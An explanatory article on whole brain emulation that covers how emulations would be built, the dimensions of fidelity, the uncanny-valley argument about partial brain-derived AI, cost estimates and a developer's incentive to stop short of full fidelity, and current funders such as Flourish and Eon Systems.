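# Incentives to use or alter brain emulations before they are faithful

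## What counts as a brain-derived system, and why might a half-faithful one be unsafe?

Whole brain emulation, informally called "uploading", is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's brain into software. Researchers would record the brain's structure in fine detail, turn the record into a computer model and run the model, which would then think and act as that person does. Nobody has done this faithfully for any animal. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades, yet the most advanced simulation of the worm reproduces only basic movement and cannot learn, according to a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on whole brain emulation.

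Work towards a full emulation will produce intermediate systems first. A brain-derived system is any program built from measurements of real brains, including models of a single brain region, modified emulations, and AI systems that borrow a method from the brain without copying a particular person. Some people who study the risks of advanced AI believe that these intermediate systems could be more dangerous than either a finished emulation or an AI that isn't based on the brain. Their reasons depend on how an emulation would work.

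### How an emulation would work

The word emulation comes from computer science, where an emulator is a program that reproduces another machine by reproducing its low-level workings. A simulation only has to get the outward results right. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford, carried the distinction over to brains and gave it a formal version. They treat a system as a state x that changes from one moment to the next by a rule f, given inputs I, and that produces outputs O by a second rule g:

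x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own rules F and G simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same as f, apart from how the states are labelled. A brain model is unlikely to pass the strict test for long, because brains are probably chaotic and small initial differences would grow until the model and the original diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise.

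Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely generate a plausible but invented answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

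Building an emulation starts with scanning, which recovers the state of one particular brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, slice it or swell it with a gel, and photograph it at a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres, fine enough to make out single synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Software then traces the neurons through the images and assembles the connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a human brain has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, so at about 100 bits per synapse the map takes up some two petabytes. The settings of the individual neurons add less than one per cent. Every method with enough resolution destroys the brain, and electron microscopy, the most established, shows the shapes of synapses but little of their chemistry.

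A connectome by itself does nothing when loaded into a computer. It resembles the stored weights of an artificial neural network without the program that uses them. Functionalization supplies that program, which consists of the rules by which neurons respond to input and change over time. The memo sorts these rules by timescale. A neuron's immediate response to a signal takes milliseconds, and its biophysics is well established. Synapses strengthen or weaken briefly over hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, and more lastingly over minutes to hours. Over days to weeks, the brain grows new connections and prunes old ones. These changes in connections are called plasticity, and they are how a brain learns. The slower ones depend on more complicated molecular machinery, and biologists understand them less well. They are also hard to observe, because microscopy that destroys the tissue cannot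 show how a synapse changes from one day to the next.

Running the model then requires a large enough computer and something for the emulated brain to sense and act on, such as a simulated or robotic body. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this last step as the test of the other two. If the model's activity or behaviour differs from the original's, then a structural detail is missing, there was too little functional data, or the modellers chose the wrong kind of model.

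In principle, this procedure doesn't require anyone to know how the brain produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that a complete inventory of the brain's parts, together with the local rules by which each part changes, would be enough, and that intelligence would emerge whether or not the experimenters could explain it. They add that in practice some understanding is necessary, if only to know which data to collect. But a developer could still have a working emulation and little idea what a given change to it would do.

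### What a developer might have before then

Sandberg and Bostrom use the phrase "partial brain emulations" for models of subsystems or small volumes of the brain. Later writers use it more broadly. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, a 2026 post, includes anything that embodies some of what makes human brains powerful, down to a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron. A partial emulation in this broader sense may be unable to speak, think or learn. Another may contain every neuron in the brain and lack only the rules for its slower changes, so it could hold a conversation for a minute but remember none of it afterwards.

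An altered emulation is a working emulation that someone has deliberately changed to improve its performance or obedience. Such a change is usually called a tweak. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, takes the idea from the economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy where firms rent emulations for less than human workers cost. In that economy, profit determines which people are copied, how the copies are trained and which tweaks are kept. Eth had expected society to choose unusually ethical people for uploading, but concedes that under Hanson's conditions market forces would probably influence the choice more than any such preference.

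Designers of neuromorphic AI study the brain for principles and build those into a program of their own, without copying any particular person's brain. ("Neuromorphic" also describes a family of low-power computer chips, which are a separate matter.) In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation in 2014, Bostrom lists some principles that were already familiar: the brain is a neural network, it learns from reward, and it processes perception in a hierarchy. He suggests that a few more such discoveries might let somebody "clobber together" an intelligent machine without getting the biology right. Eth points out that neuromorphic AI requires more conceptual understanding than emulation does, but less detailed knowledge. Where designers don't know how the brain performs some task, they can use an ordinary algorithm instead.

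These categories have no sharp boundaries. In Eth's scheme, a simulation of a generic human brain, modelled on no individual, falls between neuromorphic AI and emulation. A partial emulation becomes more like neuromorphic AI with each missing piece that its makers supply by training it on tasks. The distinction is still useful because the defects have different origins. A partial emulation lacks what nobody could measure or model, while an altered one lacks what its owner chose to remove or has gained what its owner chose to add. Neuromorphic AI has no original person to compare it with.

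### The dimensions of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a model matches the original brain, in its inner workings as well as its behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues divide it into separate scales rather than treating it as a single percentage. On most of these scales, a model could improve without improving on the others.

| Dimension | Crudest models | Most detailed models |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or invented connections | Complete, verified connectome |
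| Coverage | A small circuit | The whole brain and the nerves of the body |
| Cell types | One type of neuron | Many types, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Detail of each neuron | Simple units, as in artificial neural networks | Neurons divided into compartments |
| Plasticity | None | Full, including growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulation (chemical signals, such as dopamine, that change how neurons respond) | None | Several interacting systems with feedback |
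| Resolution in time | No representation of time | Microseconds or faster |
| Learning horizon | No learning | Years |

A company that called its model 90% faithful might mean that the model includes nine in ten neurons, the minimum Zanichelli and colleagues require to call a model "whole brain". Teams using large clusters of graphics processors have already run simulations approaching the scale of the human brain, but with drastically simplified biology, so these models rank near the top on size and near the bottom on several other measures. When Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models of worms, fish, flies, mice and humans from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, no model scored highly on all ten, and some features were missing from every model.

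Nobody could combine the scales into one sensible average either, because nobody knows how much each one matters. Emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that below some level of detail between the atom and the whole brain, the particulars stop affecting the result. Computers have such a level, since one can reproduce their logic without modelling the currents in their circuits, but turbulent fluids don't. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants placed the brain's level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Two were more optimistic, and two thought that a first emulation might need the states and positions of protein complexes. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the question as unresolved.

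A short demonstration can hide failures that appear only over longer periods. Most existing models, and most estimates of what an emulation would require, leave out plasticity. The 2026 memo calls a model without plasticity a "frozen-weights" approximation and predicts that its behaviour will remain plausible for seconds or minutes. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* similarly argues that a model might be accurate over 30 seconds but badly wrong over ten hours, by which time a real person would have formed memories and changed their mind about something.

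Adding the slow rules but getting them slightly wrong causes a different kind of error. Common antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and a single small variation in one enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. Yet patients who have lost a good deal of brain tissue can often still think and speak. From this evidence, the memo infers that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would stay coherent and recognisable while its learning, emotional control and personality drifted from the original's. If so, a developer checking that the model can do its work might notice nothing wrong. The analogy with drugs is partly reassuring, since people who take antidepressants do not usually lose their concern for others. The memo also suggests that wrong rules could push an emulation into states no living brain can enter, but the drug evidence cannot show whether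 this is true.

The levels of success in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap also separate usefulness from likeness. There are separate entries for an "individual brain emulation", which resembles one person's brain more than anyone else's, and a "social role-fit emulation", which can take over a job normally done by a human. The roadmap says it is not obvious how the higher levels relate to each other or whether reaching one entails reaching another.

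### The uncanny-valley argument

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared three routes to an AI with the general abilities of a human being and judged the neuromorphic route the most dangerous. The other two were emulation and AI designed without copying brains, which Eth calls "de novo" and which is now conventional AI. Bostrom's article of the same year explains part of the reasoning with an analogy. A student who works out the answers to an exam is likely to understand them better than one who copies a classmate, and a programmer who works from first principles will likewise understand the resulting machine better than one who copies parts of the brain. Bostrom also thought that work on emulation would probably lead to neuromorphic AI first, and then to "a distorted human-ish mind" before it could preserve a person's beliefs, desires and personality.

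Eth, then an applied physicist at Yale, turned the ranking into a curve, with a system's similarity to the human brain on the horizontal axis and its expected safety on the vertical axis. The curve combines two opposing effects. The brain is messy, so the more a system resembles one, the harder it is to align, that is, to give values of the designer's choosing. Eth draws this as a straight line sloping down. The brain also carries human values, such as compassion, but only a system especially similar to a brain would have them. Eth draws this as a curve that rises towards the right-hand end. Together the two effects produce a J-shaped curve, in which safety falls at first as similarity increases, reaches its lowest point among the neuromorphic systems, and then rises above its starting level as the system approaches a faithful emulation.

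The J-curve illustrates an argument and has no units on its axes. It is not based on data, since none of the systems it covers existed when Eth drew it and a faithful emulation still does not exist. Eth acknowledges simplifications, such as dividing all possible systems into three types, and describes most of the implications as uncertain and open to revision.

A simple calculation, which Eth does not use, shows that the valley depends on human values arriving late as similarity to the brain increases. Let s be that similarity, running from 0 to 1. Let the ease of choosing a system's values be 1 − s, and let the benefit of inherited human values be 2s⁴, which stays close to zero for most of the range and then rises sharply. The sum starts at 1, falls to about 0.63 at the halfway point and ends at 2. If the benefit is instead 2s, so that human values increase steadily with similarity, the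 sum is 1 + s, which rises throughout, and there is no valley. The numbers are invented, but in any version of the curve, messiness alone does not produce a dip followed by a recovery.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* gives the fullest recent defence of the view that an emulation could be capable without being good. It argues that an emulation needs many separate features of the brain to be humane but can become capable without most of them, so a failed emulation probably wouldn't be useless. The post concedes that its illustrations are fanciful and that a better case would draw on real people whose brain abnormalities led them to harm others. Eth gives some evidence on the other side. The brain tolerates small disturbances, so minor mistakes in an emulation may do little harm, and psychologists and psychiatrists already have ways to screen for antisocial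 tendencies. This evidence suggests that an emulation need not be perfect to be safe, but it doesn't establish how imperfect it could be.

If fidelity has eight or more dimensions, then "similarity to the brain", the horizontal axis, is no more a single quantity than "90% faithful" was. Which parts a developer copies may matter more than how many. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues this in a comment on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*. On Byrnes's account, the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm. Innate human drives, including whatever makes people capable of kindness, come from a separate "Steering Subsystem" of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own specific job, such as tracking loneliness. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, so covering them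 all would take centuries at that pace. A developer who reproduced only the cortical algorithm would get much of the brain's ability to learn without the drives that make people decent. If Byrnes is right about the anatomy, this is a concrete mechanism for the valley. It also implies that two systems at the same point on Eth's axis could differ greatly in safety, and that some brain research, such as mapping the steering groups, could lead out of the valley.

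The heights of the two ends are also open to argument. Bostrom preferred conventional AI to neuromorphic AI on the assumption that it would take a mathematical, top-down approach that forced programmers to understand what they were building. Large language models instead acquire their abilities by training on vast quantities of text, and their developers only partly understand the result, so the left end of the curve may be lower than Eth put it. At the right end, *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, records the objection that humans are often not very nice and may be a poor template. Neither Eth nor Bostrom disputes that the middle is the worst place to be, but they disagree about the right end. Bostrom leans towards getting conventional AI first, because he thinks it will eventually be the more powerful technology and that developing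 emulation beforehand would only add a second dangerous transition. Eth replies that fast-thinking emulations of able and ethical people would handle the later transition better than biological humans could.

The phrase "uncanny valley" comes from robotics, where it means the unease people feel at machines that look almost human. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations concerned with existential risk, applied it to emulations in March 2019 at a workshop held by the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research. Randal Koene, the foundation's chairman, had asked whether emulation might set off the runaway growth in machine intelligence that people fear from AI. According to Wiley's (2019) summary in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Tallinn replied that there might be a valley of highly capable emulations that "aren't quite human", and asked what would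 happen if giving up part of an emulation's humanity brought some other advantage.

On Eth's curve, research must cross the valley to reach a faithful emulation, and a developer who reaches the far side has left the valley behind. Tallinn's question raises the possibility that giving up some humanity brings an advantage, in which case the owner of a faithful emulation has a motive to go back. At least in Wiley's summary, Tallinn offered no example of such an advantage.

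Either way, the systems in the valley are dangerous only if somebody uses them. A developer could treat every partial emulation as a failed prototype, keep it private and continue to full fidelity. *Superintelligence 27* gives a reason to doubt that developers would do this, because it says that inheriting human values might require higher fidelity than making "an economically functional agent". If so, a brain-derived system would be worth money before it had human values. The uncanny-valley argument therefore depends as much on somebody having a reason to stop at partial fidelity, or to sell the systems they had by then, as it does on a premise about brains.

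## When does it pay a developer to stop short of full fidelity?

A developer might stop partway to a faithful emulation, without ever deciding to build something less than human, if it found that the remaining work would cost more than it could earn back. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 make this plausible. Researchers can roughly estimate the cost of the parts of an emulation that get a model running. They cannot estimate with any confidence the cost of adding learning over hours and days, without which a model stays faithful for only a few minutes. All the estimates are rough, and they cover costs much better than earnings.

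### Scanning a brain

Scanning is expensive, but its cost is fairly predictable. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about four years. A human brain is some 2,400 times larger, so the same method would need 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. The gel method, which uses cheaper light microscopes, might reduce this to 16,000 microscope-years and $4 billion. This lower estimate assumes the best tissue preparation method and much faster optics, which do not yet reach the necessary resolution. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records a more optimistic view from Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome, who suggested that one year and less than $100 million would be enough.

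People then have to correct the tracing software's mistakes. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Maximilian Schons, who led the project behind the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, credits PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, with reducing this work 80-fold. The same reduction on human tissue would still leave nearly four billion hours. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm connectome, in 1986, and costs about $100 in recent projects on small animals. To produce a human connectome for $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to one cent per neuron.

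A developer also has to choose what to record before anyone knows what an emulation needs. Stains can show which receptor proteins sit at each synapse, but each extra round of staining adds imaging time and cost. A model that will never learn can probably do without many of these stains. But scanning destroys the tissue, so a developer that skipped stains to save money could not add them later. If it then wanted a model that learns, it might have to scan a different person's brain.

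### The rules of learning

The rules for a neuron's fast responses look tractable, and the main open question is how much detail to model in each neuron. Simulating a neuron as a set of compartments takes roughly 100 times as much computing as simulating it as a single point.

Schons describes a fruit fly model that a group at UC Berkeley ran in 2024 using only the fast rules. The group gave each of the fly's 140,000 neurons its measured connections, sent simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. The firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. It could not fly, court or learn, and the group had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with the feeding response.

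Learning requires a different kind of data. Modellers need to know how a neuron of a certain type, in a certain state and receiving certain inputs, will have changed an hour or a week later. Brain scans of living people are unlikely to reveal this, because each measurement averages over thousands to millions of neurons and many different rules could produce the same average. The more direct method is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, wait, and then fix them chemically and examine them. Since fixing kills the cell, each one gives a result for a single moment. The memo estimates the cost of such a programme according to how many measurements it would need:

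| Measurements | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 million |
| 10 million | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | $5–10 billion |
| 10 billion | $0.5–1 trillion |

Nobody knows which row applies. Researchers used about a hundred recordings to work out how the timing of signals changes one type of synapse, but no one has tried to establish the full learning rules for even one of the brain's hundreds of neuron types. A million measurements might be enough if each type can be studied separately, but it could take 100 million or more if the types influence one another's learning.

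So learning isn't necessarily the most expensive part of an emulation. It costs a small fraction of a $4 billion scan in the first row, and more than the scan in the third. But a developer has to budget for the whole range, and might spend the money without getting an answer. Neurons in a dish may not behave as they do in a brain, and there is little to check them against. According to Schons, the best recordings from a living worm cover about half of its neurons for a few minutes.

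Progress in AI could make the last step relatively more expensive by making the earlier ones cheaper. Software can take over tracing and proofreading, whereas a batch of cultured neurons needs one to three months to mature. One possible way round this is to simulate the molecules inside a synapse instead of growing one. A simulated measurement would currently cost $20,000 to $2 million, against $30 to $100 for a physical one, but according to the memo, AI has much more room to reduce the cost of simulated measurements than of physical ones.

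### Running the model

A developer with a working emulation then has to pay to run it. The memo estimates that one human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100s, chips common in AI data centres. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, far more than human or AI labour.

Nearly all the computation goes into synapses. A straightforward simulation updates each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, with about eight arithmetic operations per update:

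1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁴ × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

This would take about 200,000 H100s, or between 400,000 and a million after accounting for moving data in and out of memory. However, neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of the updates change nothing. A program that updated a synapse only when a signal arrived could run the simulation 10 to 50 times more efficiently. Storing the numbers less precisely would double the speed again.

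After these savings, memory determines the cost, because the computer has to hold the state of every synapse, including the idle ones. In the memo's most cautious case this takes about 3.5 petabytes, or roughly 40,000 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. The cheaper cases assume that developers can reduce the total to one or two petabytes by deleting many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has validated for detailed brain models. The $20,000 figure therefore already depends on giving up an unknown amount of fidelity to save money.

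Learning also adds to the hourly cost. A synapse that can change needs a record of its recent activity, which roughly doubles the memory it takes up, so a model without long-term plasticity should run on about half as many chips. A model of one region with 1% of the brain's synapses would need about 1% of the memory, or 200 chips and $400 an hour on the memo's central estimate.

These figures are rough guides to scale. The memo was written with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and describes its appendices, which hold most of the detailed arithmetic, as less polished and mostly Claude's writing. The nearest practical test suggests that the estimates may be optimistic. According to the memo, an emulation would run at up to five times the speed of a living brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, with far fewer synapses than a real brain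 has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of a living brain's speed. According to Schons, the processors spent most of the time waiting for messages from one another.

### Budgets and dates

Schons also estimates that a whole project to build an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, might take three to eight years and cost about $100 million. If that worked, a first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, and a first human emulation would cost tens of billions by the late 2040s. Schons calls these numbers optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the work could take ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human. The human budget also depends on equipment prices falling, because Schons estimates that a first human connectome alone would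 cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices.

Neuroscientists in general expect a longer wait. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them and found median predicted dates of 2045 for emulating a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The typical respondent therefore expected an emulated worm at about the time when Schons expects an emulated human. Only about 8% of those invited took part, so the sample may be unrepresentative.

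It is also unclear how faithful a model Schons's tens of billions would buy. Schons lists plasticity among the components that any viable emulation must have, but the memo interprets the forecast as the price of a model without plasticity. Both say the first human emulation would probably be generic, because researchers would have to combine data from many brains to get enough. It would have no particular person's memories or character. A faithful copy of one individual would be a further step, for which Schons gives no budget.

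### The stopping rule

Suppose that a developer builds its model in steps, each with an added cost c and added earnings e. After k steps its running net is

N(k) = (e₁ − c₁) + (e₂ − c₂) + … + (eₖ − cₖ)

The developer stops where N is highest. In the simplest case, it stops as soon as the next step would cost more than it earns, but it will accept a loss on one step if a later one more than repays it. Harm to other people counts only if a court, a regulator or a loss of customers makes the developer pay for it.

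The following example uses invented numbers, in billions of dollars.

| Step | Added cost | Added earnings | Running net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one brain region | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B: whole brain, no learning | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| C: faithful learning | 10 | 3 | −5.8 |

The developer stops after step B. Step C would bring in more money than A or B, but it would earn only 30 cents for each dollar spent, compared with $3 for A and $2 for B. Even a developer that sincerely prefers a faithful emulation could be unable to persuade investors to lose seven billion dollars on the last step.

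Suppose a law makes the developer liable for harm that B causes. If the developer expects to pay more than 1.0, B becomes less profitable than A. The developer then chooses A rather than C, because C still loses 5.8. To make C the best choice, a reward would have to exceed 7.0 without the liability (the difference between 1.2 and −5.8) and 6.0 with it. Penalties on the middle step can therefore keep a developer from taking it, but in this example they do little to move anyone towards full fidelity.

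The threshold of 6.0 assumes that the developer pays the penalty only if it stops at B. A company that had to sell B for some years to finance C would pay the penalty even if it went on to C, so the reward would have to rise by the same amount. With a liability of 1.5, the reward would have to exceed 7.5, which is more than if B carried no penalty. A liability imposed only after the developer has built B must exceed 2.0 to make it return to A, because the 1.0 it spent on B cannot be recovered and withdrawing B would sacrifice 2.0 in earnings.

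Reaching C would not necessarily be best for society either. Suppose that B does 4.0 of harm to others. B is then worth −2.8, so A is the best of the three and C, at −5.8, is still the worst. Paying for C would make sense only if a faithful emulation brought more than 6.0 of benefits to people other than its owner. Those who think that such emulations could make the arrival of advanced AI safer may well believe this, but the developer's accounts would not include those benefits.

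The last step to full fidelity might earn a developer little. Buyers pay for differences they can detect, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard criteria for judging an emulation. If a model with slightly wrong learning rules passes the same short demonstration as a faithful one, the faithful one is hard to sell for more. The earnings would also come late. For an investor who expects a 10% annual return, $3 billion received in 20 years is worth about $450 million today, although some of the costs would also come later. Foresight Institute lists a preference for short-term scientific goals among the obstacles to funding emulation research.

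Step C might also fail. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked how likely it was that the structure of a well-preserved brain would be enough to build an emulation, even in theory, and the median answer was about 40%. If the developer in the example put its chance of success at 40% and had to spend the 10 either way, C would have to earn more than 25 when it worked. The necessary reward would rise from 7.0 to 22. The 40% is only illustrative, since a real project could also use data from living brains and could fail for reasons unrelated to preservation.

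### Where the rule breaks down

The rule leads to a different choice if earnings jump only at full fidelity. If B added no earnings in the example, the developer would choose between A and C. It would go on to C if the finished emulation added more than 11 in earnings, the combined cost of the two remaining steps. There is some reason to expect such a jump. A model without plasticity might be almost worthless as a substitute for a person, because an employer would get little from a worker who forgot everything after a minute.

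However, the owner of such a model could restart it from the same state for each short task, and a pharmaceutical company studying a drug's immediate effects might not need it to learn at all. The jump might also come before full fidelity. An employer needs a worker who learns, but has much less reason to care whether it learns exactly as the original person did. A developer might therefore give the model a cruder learning rule, or fill in what it could not measure by training the model until it performed well. "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads", a proposal at the 2023 Foresight Institute workshop, was to train a network on video and audio from a mouse's whole life and then check it against a connectome, without fully working out the neuroscience. Its estimated cost was $10 million, a hundredth of Schons's figure for a mouse. If methods like this produce useful models, developers can stop profitably between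 B and C, and have less reason to pay for C.

Funders who want to preserve a particular person are a clearer exception. At the same workshop, Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, distinguished two motives for emulation: continuing one's own life and putting uploaded brains to work. He argued that emulation is economically viable only if its total cost is no higher than that of AI with human-level general abilities. That test suits the second motive much better than the first. Someone hoping to survive as an emulation gains nothing from a generic brain or a model that cannot form memories, however well it sells, and may be willing to pay far more than the emulation could earn. In the example, a group of such people could supply the missing 7.0. But they would have to keep control of the project, because if they shared it with investors who wanted a return, those investors would still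 have a reason to sell B along the way.

The developer may not have to pay the whole cost of C either. The memo suggests that working out the learning rules is closer to a one-time expense for the whole field than a cost for each brain, because people differ more in their wiring than in the rules by which it changes. If public laboratories paid for that work and published the results, a company's cost for C could fall from 10 to below 3, and it would go on to full fidelity without any reward. But the similarity of the rules across brains also discourages a company from paying first, since competitors could use any findings it failed to keep secret.

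Costs may also fall with time, which would make stopping at B temporary. The price of reconstructing a neuron has halved about every five years, on average, since 1986. If the cost of step C fell at the same rate, it would drop from 10 to 3 in about nine years, and the developer could sell B in the meantime. But there is no particular reason to expect that rate, because nobody has yet measured a full set of learning rules.

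Finally, the example leaves out partial models that are not steps toward a faithful one. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project, funded by private donors, to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to spend five years collecting about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people and to train an AI model on it. One of its instruments measures blood flow and oxygen, which are indirect signs of what large groups of neurons are doing. Spending more on the same kind of data would not turn the model into an emulation, because the data don't record individual synapses, so the project has no step C to price.

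## Who pays for partial brain models today, and what do they want from them?

Stanford's donors are paying for a brain model that will not lead to an emulation, and much larger investors are funding similar work. Flourish, a New York company, raised $500 million in 2026 to study real neurons in the hope of designing better AI. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that does want to emulate whole brains, raised $3.5 million in early-stage (seed) funding. Research agencies, medical companies and charities also fund brain models or the tools for making them. Few uses of these models require a faithful emulation, although some drug research would need parts of one that nobody can yet build.

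### Flourish

Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who previously worked on Internet Explorer, founded Flourish in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), which summarises a Wired report, puts the company's valuation at $2.5 billion. Bezos reportedly supplied about a fifth of the $500 million. The other investors included Lux Capital, Alphabet's investment arm GV, and Catalio, a healthcare fund.

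Catalio's managing partner, Jacob Vogelstein, says Flourish is looking for "the algorithms underlying intelligence", according to a Citybiz article reprinted in Simplify's *Flourish AI*, a company profile on a job site. Flourish plans to equip its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes. Its research there will include cortical columns, groups of neurons in the brain's outer layer that many researchers think are important for processing information.

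The founders hope to learn how the brain works with so little energy and data. Reardon wants an artificial brain that runs on 50 watts or less, and i-SCOOP gives the target as 20 to 50 watts. Reardon points out that a baby learns a language from a couple of hundred thousand utterances, while a language model must be trained repeatedly on a vast library. In the nearer term, Flourish wants to build a model that keeps learning while it runs on a consumer device. Flourish is reportedly talking to a chipmaker about a processor for this model.

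None of this requires a faithful emulation. A researcher at Flourish might notice that a pattern of connections recurs in the microscope images, guess what it computes, and build that computation into an artificial network. If the network learned from less data as a result, the guess would be useful even if the rest of the network hardly resembled a brain. The company would have no reason to reproduce anyone's memories. Because every biological detail it kept would use computer memory and power, it would also have a reason to discard most of them.

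Continual learning is also easier for Flourish than for someone building an emulation, because Flourish's model doesn't have to change as a particular brain would. Flourish only needs a rule that lets the model learn new things without forgetting old ones, and it can test a candidate rule by measuring how well the model performs. It can therefore avoid the most uncertain cost of an emulation and still sell a product that learns.

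Flourish's interest in cortical columns is relevant to the uncanny-valley argument. A company that studied only the columns, and succeeded, could end up with roughly what Byrnes described, the cortex's learning algorithm without human drives. But columns are only one of its subjects, and a low-power model on a consumer device may be far less capable than the systems that worried Bostrom and Eth.

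Flourish has not yet released a product or published a benchmark result, i-SCOOP notes. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, but Citybiz, again citing Wired, says the founders don't yet know how to build what they have in mind. The valuation therefore reflects what investors think such an algorithm might be worth, discounted for the chance that nobody finds it. If they put the chance of success at one in ten, success would have to be worth about $25 billion, even before allowing for the wait.

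Some of those investors had close ties to the company. Reardon is a venture partner at Lux, according to Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026), and Catalio co-founded Flourish. Their willingness to pay that price is weaker evidence of demand than if strangers had paid it, although Bezos alone invested about $100 million.

### What efficiency is worth

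The human brain runs on about 20 watts. According to Wired, a single chip in an AI training cluster uses more than 30 times as much, or over 600 watts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because one chip can serve many users at once. If it served 30 people, it would use about 20 watts for each of them. Buyers care about the energy needed for a given amount of useful work, and Flourish has published no figure for that.

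Even a large energy saving would be worth little if electricity were plentiful. Running a 600-watt chip for a year takes about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, which costs $530 at an illustrative price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting the same chip for the year at $2 an hour costs about $17,500. Replacing it with a 50-watt machine that did the same work would save about $480 in electricity, less than 3% of the rent.

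The saving can be worth far more when the owner of a data centre cannot get more power, because the owner can use the saved power to sell more computing. A site with 60 megawatts available for computing could run 100,000 of the 600-watt chips or 1.2 million of the 50-watt machines. If each machine did as much work as a chip, the owner could sell 12 times as much computing without a larger grid connection. A shortage of memory chips has a similar effect, because halving the memory a program needs lets the owner run twice as many copies on the same hardware.

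A faithful emulation would make this problem worse. The brain uses little power partly because of its biological hardware, and a program running on ordinary chips would lose that advantage. At 600 watts each, the 10,000 to 40,000 chips estimated for one human emulation would draw 6 to 24 megawatts, at least 120,000 times Flourish's upper target. A buyer who wants efficiency should therefore prefer a system that uses a few of the brain's principles to a complete copy of the brain.

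The Biological Computing Co. uses living neurons to do part of the processing for AI models, so it doesn't have to model a brain. Its press release describes converting images and video into signals for cultured cells, reading out the cells' activity and passing the result to an existing AI model (The Biological Computing Co., 2026). The company says this improves the model's performance and reduces the cost of computing. It also looks for biological principles that could inform new AI designs.

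Investors are also backing companies that pursue more efficient AI without emulating brains. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that Flapping Airplanes, a research lab founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion to train AI with less data and computing power. Its valuation had quadrupled since January. Lux, which helped lead the funding round, has also invested in Flourish, so it could profit from Flapping Airplanes even if Flourish's microscopes revealed nothing useful.

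### Eon Systems

Eon Systems describes its mission on its website as "emulating human-scale intelligence". Its advisers include Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, and Robin Hanson. The company became known for a fruit fly brain model connected to a simulated body. According to The Decoder, the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and a human brain in the long term.

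Eon Systems' stated goal is closer to a faithful emulation than Flourish's. Its *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* describes a team dedicated to producing the "highest-fidelity brain emulation". But a company could meet that goal by building a better model than its rivals, even if all the models were poor.

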